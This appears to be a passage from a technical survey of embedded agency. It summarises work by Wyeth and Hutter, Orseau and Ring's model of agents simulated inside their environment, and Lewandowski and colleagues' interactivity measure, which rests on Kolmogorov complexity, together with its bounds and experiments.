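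With the oracle, the agent's own policy still belongs to its hypothesis class, so its predictions converge along the history it actually produces. Wyeth also argues that, with the oracle, a joint mixture over policies and environments gives every history the same probability, up to a constant factor, as two separate mixtures. An agent can therefore learn that it is embedded even if it starts by assuming that its policy and environment are separate, and can learn that they are separate if it starts without that assumption.

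### Agents simulated inside their environment

In 2012 Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a model in which the agent is only a set of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter think the model captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt its use as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on the agent's computation from a similar picture. Its environments can simulate any algorithm and follow the same local rule everywhere. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a machine that a finite region of the environment simulates. Because that region has finite memory, there are always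 sequences of inputs and outputs that the agent cannot produce, so the designer does not have to impose a limit.

The agent's objective is not reward but interactivity, which measures how much its past helps to predict its future behaviour:

$$I=K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

K is the length of the shortest program that prints the agent's future inputs and outputs. The program is given the agent's past only in the second term. An agent that repeats 01 forever has low interactivity because a short program can print its future even without its past. An agent that behaves like a series of coin tosses also has low interactivity, because its past does not help to predict its future.

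Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's capacity sets upper and lower bounds on the highest interactivity it can reach. Kolmogorov complexity, K, is not computable, so in practice they compare the agent's prediction errors when it keeps learning with its errors when it stops. They prove that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal by this measure, which is nearly true by definition because the measure is zero for a predictor that no longer changes. In their experiments, the agent observed only its own actions. Deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, and larger ones reached higher levels, while the interactivity of a deep nonlinear network collapsed.

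Lewandowski and colleagues treat the agent as part of its environment, but assume that the outside world can affect the agent's memory only through its inputs. They prove that the agent is then equivalent to an ordinary agent that exchanges actions and observations with a partly hidden environment, which restores much of the separation between agent and environment. An opponent that wrote into the agent's memory by another route would violate the assumption about memory. Bounded optimality requires comparing the agent's reward with that of other programs on the same hardware, and their theorems do not include this comparison.
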